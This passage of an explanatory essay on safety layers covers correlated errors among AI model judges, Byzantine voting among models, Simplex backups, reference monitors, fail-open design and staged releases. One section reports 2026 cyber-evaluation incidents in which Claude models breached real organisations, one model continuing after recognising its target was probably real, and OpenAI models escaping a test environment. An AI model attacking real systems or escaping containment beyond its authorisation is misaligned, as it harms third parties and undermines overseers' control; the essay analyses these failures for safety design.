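For three models with a correlation of 0.56, this gives the equivalent of 1.4 independent votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 at that correlation, so adding more models would never provide the equivalent of two independent votes.

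*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, instead of the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The choice of questions exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people also disagree on many of them, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose.

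Voting can even add mistakes. On the Colombian law questions, the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, but a vote among 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But someone has to know which model is best to rely on it, and a vote gives some protection against choosing a bad one. In Hossain and colleagues' 400 cases, the vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, slightly better than their average of 92%. On a second set of 300 cases, the vote was right 68% of the time, worse than their average of 71%.

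Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less alike. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from 1.9 to 3.8 effective votes, and its accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. But a panel of only the three most accurate models did better still, so selecting for independence alone would have produced a less accurate panel.

A model that grades another can also be biased towards models like itself. When Goel and colleagues used a large Qwen model as the judge, it marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). According to Kim and colleagues, one cause is that when a judge would have got a question wrong itself, it accepts answers that make the same mistake and rejects correct ones. It therefore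 tends to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones, which is a problem if developers use today's models to check more capable successors.

The same applies when one model writes software and another checks it for security flaws. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. If the checker misses 40% of the model's own flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and a test with planted flaws would understate its miss rate on the model's code by a factor of four. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws. This is good evidence that the systems are useful, but it doesn't show how many flaws they would find in code written by similar models.

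### Byzantine agreement among models

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running 3f + 1 models side by side for critical decisions, where f is the number of faulty models the system can tolerate, and acting only when enough of them agree. With four models, three would have to approve an action, so one faulty or malicious model could not force it through. They cite the Space Shuttle's four main computers as evidence that this redundancy works, though a single cracked diode later made all four disagree.

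The mathematical guarantee holds only if no more than f models are faulty at once. This is likely when models fail independently, but shared training data can cause more than f to fail together. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a single flaw affecting more than f models voids the guarantee, and they recommend using models with different designs, training data and suppliers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that even models from different families may share sources of training data, and proposes measuring how often models fail together before choosing which ones vote.

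As with the bank's four replicas, if four models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together about 0.06% of the time. If half of each model's errors come from causes that affect all four, the rate rises to about 0.5%, and the operator is running four models to halve the error rate of one. The half is a guess, but the coding agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment also shared many of their failures.

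A majority vote can also be wrong. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules recognise an object as a plastic bag, the fifth misclassifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the fifth module were right, the vote would overrule the only correct warning. The designers could make the car brake whenever one module detects a person, but then a single faulty module could stop it in traffic. Chemical plants face the same trade-off when deciding whether one sensor or two should be needed to trigger an automatic shutdown. deVadoss and Artzt suggest varying the number of votes required according to the action.

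They also list drawbacks. Tolerating one fault can take four times the computing, and voting among the models adds delay. The extra software can have bugs of its own, and designers have to decide what to do when the models disagree. Two language models can word the same correct answer differently, so the system has to reduce their answers to something it can compare, such as "brake" or "continue".

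*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that coordinates models without a leader. Some models write answers, and others score them. It combines the scores using a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a few dishonest scoring models cannot pull the result far. This works if most of the scoring models are honest, but the result can still be wrong if honest models make the same mistake.

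Leaving the negotiation to the models seems to work badly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 small Qwen3 models exchanged messages to agree on a number, with no reason to prefer one number over another. Larger groups agreed less often even when every model was cooperating, and a single disruptive model was enough to make agreement collapse. Merely warning the models that others might be disruptive also made them less likely to finish. More capable models might do better, but there is little reason to try, since ordinary software can count the votes.

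### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it can break into computer systems. These tests are a safeguard meant to reveal dangerous abilities before the public can use them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how some of these tests led its Claude models to access the real systems of three organisations.

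The models were supposed to search simulated networks for hidden information. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside company called Irregular had set up, did. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional.

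Isolation was almost the only barrier. Anthropic says the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in its released versions, which is standard in such tests because the safeguards would hide what a model can do. The instructions made matters worse because a model that believed it was in a simulation had less reason to hold back.

Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports the harm:

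- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four test runs it took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model also got into part of a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application.

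The break-ins were induced failures, because they would not have happened without the safety tests. They were rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The evidence had been in the logs for months, but it could not help anyone until someone read them. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

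Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the cause, but it doesn't account for everything the models did. The research model stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was probably real and continued, sometimes reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Anthropic has an interest in the milder description. It has hired METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

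The tests also had a common-cause failure. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The three competitors had separate models and safety teams, but all relied on Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by the same partner.

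Correct network settings would not have prevented every break-in that summer. The OpenAI models whose case prompted Anthropic's review had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions.

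On July 23 Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations. This stopped further accidents, but it also kept the company from using those tests to learn what its newest models could do. It has since promised closer monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its partners' systems. The company would probably have found the mistake in a few seconds if it had tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment before starting the model.

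## Adding protection with less new complexity

Trying to reach the internet from inside a test environment takes almost no effort and adds no new part that can fail. Few protective layers require so little, but designers can often get most of the protection they want from something simple, and they can limit the damage when a layer goes wrong.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple one stands by, and a switch selects which is in charge. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the design in 2001 in a paper that Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises under the same title. Engineers can verify the simple controller even though they can't fully verify the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points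 out that the two don't need to do the same things, because the backup only has to keep the system safe. In a car with power steering, for example, the driver can still turn the wheels by hand when the power fails, although it takes more strength.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a faster program may be too complicated to prove correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* present this as an exam in which Joe knows bubble sort but has only a 50%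 chance of getting a faster method right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If Joe hands in only the fast program, he gets an A or an F, but if he adds the check and the bubble sort backup, he gets an A or a B.

Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha's switch instead rejects any command that might take the machine to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, and allows the rest.

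The *recovery region* is the set of states from which the simple controller can return the machine to its target without breaking any limit, such as a maximum engine speed. It has to be smaller than the set of permitted states, just as a driver has to brake before the car reaches a wall. If the machine behaves approximately linearly, engineers can calculate the largest ellipsoid of states that fits inside the limits and that the machine will never leave while the simple controller is in charge. The switch then acts at the edge of the ellipsoid.

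Suppose the simple controller for a car just brakes. On a dry road, the car can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. On a wet road, it can decelerate at only half that rate and needs 50 metres. If the designers assume a dry road but the road is wet, the switch acts at 25 metres and the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. If they assume a wet road but the road is dry, the switch acts at 50 metres and overrides a complex controller that would have braked safely at 30 metres, which is a false trip.

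So the difficulty moves from the complex controller to the switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the switching logic can only be as good as the description of the recovery region, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system. Two attempts to improve the rule also make the simple part of the system more complex. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), one variant passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) added a second monitor to handle some physical failures, since a damaged machine may no longer be able to recover from the same states.

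Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose backup control software is based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The 777 that pitched up near Perth also had this backup, but the problem started with a failed accelerometer, and a simple controller can't correct for false information about where the aircraft is heading.

The US Air Force has a related system that takes over from an F-16's pilot and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory is describing its own technology, and its count omits any needless pull-ups, but the failures a safety layer prevented are rarely this easy to count.

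### Sha's model of complexity and effort

Sha starts from three assumptions. More complex software has more bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and budgets are limited. The simplest formula that fits them gives the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity (roughly, how many cases a tester would have to check), E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

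Suppose that one complex program built with the whole budget has kCt/E = 0.1. Here is what the same budget buys in other arrangements, if the programs fail independently and the switch to a backup always works:

| How the budget is spent | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs that vote | 16.7% |
| One program a tenth as complex | 1.0% |
| A complex program and an equally complex backup, half each | 3.3% |
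| A complex program and a backup a tenth as complex, half each | 0.36% |

Voting does worse because each team gets only a third of the budget, which triples each program's failure rate. The last row supports Simplex, but the complex program gets only half the budget and fails 18% of the time, so users have to make do with the backup more often. If the switch misses 10% of the complex program's failures, the total failure rate rises from 0.36% to 2.1%.

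According to Foo's summary, one version is more reliable than three nearly all the time, but this depends on how reliable the software already is. By the same formula, three versions are more reliable when the single program's chance of failure is below about 4.4%. When that chance is 0.1%, three independent versions would fail only 0.0027% of the time. However, if more than a third of each version's failures have a shared cause, the single program is more reliable, whatever its own chance of failure.

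The experiments with separately written programs don't clearly show that a single program is better either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. If tripling the effort cut that to a third, one program would fail on 0.023%, still about six times as often as their groups of three. For the programs written by AI coding agents, the two approaches would fail almost equally often, with 129 failures per million inputs for one program and 131 for a group. Sha derived the formula from plausible assumptions, not measurements, so extra effort may reduce failures by more or less than this in practice. The argument for a *simple* backup is stronger than the argument against several versions, because it depends only on the first assumption, that simple programs have fewer bugs.

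### A small trusted core

Simplex can't protect a system if a bug in the complex controller can overwrite the switch. Sha therefore wants proof that the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs in time and works despite the faults it is meant to survive.

Computer security has a similar idea, the *reference monitor*, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It is the part of a system that decides whether a program may read a file or use a device, and it has to meet three requirements:

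- every request goes through it
- no other program can change it
- it is small enough for people to check completely.

If the monitor meets its requirements, a bug elsewhere can't give anyone access that the monitor would refuse. seL4 is a well-known small core, which *SoK* (2024) describes as the first operating-system microkernel with a full proof that its code meets its specification. The survey also warns that even formally verified software can have bugs and security flaws.

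A core stays small only if its designers leave things out. If users demand the highest quality from secure software, the National Academies write, "something else must give". That can be features, speed or money. If the core breaks, everything that depends on it also breaks.

CrowdStrike's sensor met the first requirement reasonably well from inside the Windows kernel, but reading frequently updated patterns there made the kernel code larger and harder to check. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows makes this possible, and that the Windows ecosystem still needs a good deal of work before security products can run without kernel code.

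### Checking once, at the ends

Designers can also reduce complexity by putting a check in one place instead of many. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued for this in the early 1980s, in what is known as the *end-to-end argument*. Checks on each network link would miss errors like those the load balancer caused at Amazon S3, so the recipient of a file has to check the whole file anyway. The link checks then add little to correctness and are worth having only if they save time.

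Whether link-by-link checks save time depends on the error rate. Suppose a file crosses ten links. If each link damages one transfer in 1,000, about 1% of files arrive damaged, and resending them takes little time. If each link damages one in ten, about 65% of files arrive damaged, and catching errors at each link is much faster.

An end-to-end check comes too late to prevent harm that happens in transit. For example, a server that relies on the final recipient to reject bad messages can still be overloaded by them.

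### Fail-open or fail-closed

Whether a check should fail open or fail closed depends on which would do less harm. If a shop sells $50,000 worth of goods an hour and would lose $500 an hour to bots without its filter, the filter should fail open.

Cloudflare has come to the same conclusion about its bot filter, whose failure in November 2025 took down customers' websites. *Code Orange* (2025) says the software should have let the traffic pass and, at worst, detected bots less accurately. Cloudflare (2026) reports that the company has since added a better first choice, called "fail stale". If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked, and it fails open only if there is no old file. Old settings suit a bot filter, which loses accuracy slowly without updates, but they would be dangerous for a list of stolen passwords or cancelled keys, where the newest entry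 may be the one that matters.

A nuclear weapon should fail closed, because an accidental explosion would be far worse than a damaged weapon that never works again. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) praises the American approach, which relies on simple mechanical parts and avoids software. It has three elements:

- **Isolation** keeps stray electricity away from the detonators.
- **Incompatibility** means that the arming signal is one that lightning or a damaged wire could not produce by chance.
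- **Inoperability** means that in a fire, for example, a part the weapon needs will fail before the isolation does.

The average harm from a check's failures is a poor guide if an attacker can cause those failures on purpose. If flooding a filter with requests makes it fail open, the worst attacks will come when the filter is off.

### Keeping one mistake from reaching everything

Most of the large outages of 2024 to 2026 were expensive because one mistake reached every machine within minutes. A *staged release* sends each change to a small group first, and to larger groups only if the first group keeps working. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

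Releasing an update in stages delays protection for some computers. With three stages and a four-hour wait after each of the first two, the last computers get protection against a new attack eight hours after the first. The wait also has to be long enough for the slowest harmful effect to appear. OpenAI's telemetry service did much of its harm only after stored addresses expired, and the defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage caused no trouble for more than three months after its gradual release.

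A monitor can also do less harm if it works from a copy of the traffic, outside the path that requests take, because customers don't notice if it crashes. But it can only report harm after the fact, and somebody has to read the reports. It can also still use up scarce resources that the monitored system needs, as OpenAI's telemetry service did.

Automatic repair needs a cap on how much it can do alone. Suppose a load balancer may remove at most 20 of 100 servers. If its health checks wrongly reject all 100, 80 stay in use instead of none. But if the checks correctly reject 40 failed servers, the cap keeps 20 of them in use, and a quarter of requests fail until an engineer raises the limit. At AWS in October 2025, health checks kept removing healthy machines, and engineers had to turn off automatic failover by hand.

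People also need to practise recovery, because protective layers can block it. In both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025, its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. When Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots went down, customers who weren't already logged in to its dashboard could not log in to change their settings, because the login page uses that test.

### What CrowdStrike and Cloudflare changed

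Most of CrowdStrike's changes add checks that would have caught its faulty file. Its build tools now compare the number of fields in a pattern's definition with the number the sensor supplies, and its tests try a specific value in every field, not just a wildcard. The company tests each new pattern individually and releases it in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install updates. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. CrowdStrike published this list 18 days after the outage, too early to show whether the changes work.

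Cloudflare had a second global outage on December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the first. Engineers had changed a security tool to protect customers from a flaw in React, a widely used web framework, and for about 25 minutes the network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it. As in November, the change had gone everywhere at once, because Cloudflare released new software in stages but not new settings, which reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

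The company made the repairs its top priority and announced in May 2026 that they were complete. A new system called Snapstone releases settings gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes go to free customers first. Staff have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on April 7. AI reviewers check all code against a list of rules, including one against the kind of shortcut that turned an oversized file into a fatal error in November.

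Cloudflare says that these rules would have stopped both outages before the code went live. That is probably true, but the company wrote the rules knowing what had gone wrong. Its later record is a better test. In January, before the work was finished, an automated routing change went wrong at its Miami site. On August 13, 2026, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems still had no entry newer than the May announcement. Even if the list was complete, this is weak evidence that the rules work, because it covers only the first three and a half months. A company that averages two large outages a year would have none in a period that long more than half the time.

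Most of these changes are also protective layers. A bug in Snapstone could delay an urgent security rule, and the 18 backup ways in give an intruder more to try. The changes are still easier to justify than most layers because each responds to a problem that had just occurred.

### Removing hazards and old layers

Removing a hazard is often the best way to avoid a failed safeguard, because the safeguard is no longer needed. Dulac and colleagues rank removing a hazard above guarding against it, and argue that simpler designs with fewer connections can usually achieve the same basic goals. Cloudflare did some of this when it removed connections between services that didn't need each other. Those connections can no longer spread a failure, and nobody has to monitor them. But removal can mean giving up something useful, such as when a company avoids the risk of losing card numbers by not storing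 them and its customers have to type them in every time.

Layers also stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. The owners of Fermi 1 removed the zirconium plates only after the meltdown. A company could schedule regular reviews of each layer and check what it had stopped since the previous review. A layer that has stopped nothing may still be worth keeping if it guards against something very rare, so reviewers also have to ask whether the danger still exists.

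Removing a protective layer can go wrong, like any other change. Slack made its outage much worse by withdrawing its DNSSEC signatures while other servers still required them. SentinelOne's outage came from an old system that the company was replacing but had not yet switched off. The risk is lower if operators first switch a layer off for a small share of traffic and keep a quick way to turn it back on.

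### A worked decision

Suppose a company is considering a layer that stops 90% of a kind of attack. The attack happens 0.2 times a year on average and costs 100 (in thousands of dollars, say). The layer itself causes an outage once every 20 years, which costs 200, and 20 false trips a year, which cost 0.2 each. Over a year, the company can expect

- a benefit of 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18
- outages costing 0.05 × 200 = 10
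- false trips costing 20 × 0.2 = 4.

The net gain is 4, so the layer is worth adding. But the figure of 200 is based on an outage that affects only some of the company's sites. If an outage hits every site at once and costs 400, outages cost 20 a year and the company has a net loss of 6.

The table shows how far each estimate could move, with the others fixed, before the layer stopped paying.

| Input | Estimate | The layer loses money if it is |
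|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 0.2 | below 0.16 |
| Share stopped | 90% | below 70% |
| Cost of an attack | 100 | below 78 |
| Outages per year | 0.05 | above 0.07 |
| Cost of an outage | 200 | above 280 |
| False trips per year | 20 | above 40 |

The false trips happen most often but matter least, since their number would have to double to change the conclusion. If the other estimates are sound, whether the layer is worth adding depends on the cost of an outage, because the two plausible values, 200 and 400, lie on either side of the break-even cost of 280. This means the layer is worth adding only if fewer than 40% of its outages hit every site.

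The attack rate could also reverse the answer. If the company based its estimate on two attacks in ten years, the true rate could easily be 0.1, and the layer would lose 5 a year even with the cheaper outages. Measuring that rate well from the company's own records would take decades, but an engineer can probably find out in an afternoon whether every site receives the same update at the same moment.

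Johnson and Butler similarly advise choosing flight computer designs whose reliability depends only on measurable numbers. In one of their examples, a pair of processors must fail no more than twice in a million ten-hour flights. With coverage of 0.9990 the pair fails about three times in a million, and with 0.9996 about 1.8 times, so whether it meets the limit depends on the fourth decimal place of coverage. They calculate that measuring coverage that precisely would take about 20,000 deliberate faults, or 14 days at one a minute, which they consider acceptable. They would reject a faster design that needed hundreds of such measurements.

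The company can also reduce the cost of an outage, which determines whether the layer is worth adding. Suppose it releases updates to a tenth of its sites first and always catches a bad one there. An outage then costs 40 instead of 400. If delaying updates to the other sites lowers the share of attacks stopped from 90% to 80%, the benefit is 16, the outages cost 2 and the false trips still cost 4, for a net gain of 10 a year. If attacks were half as common as the company thought, the net gain would be 2 a year.
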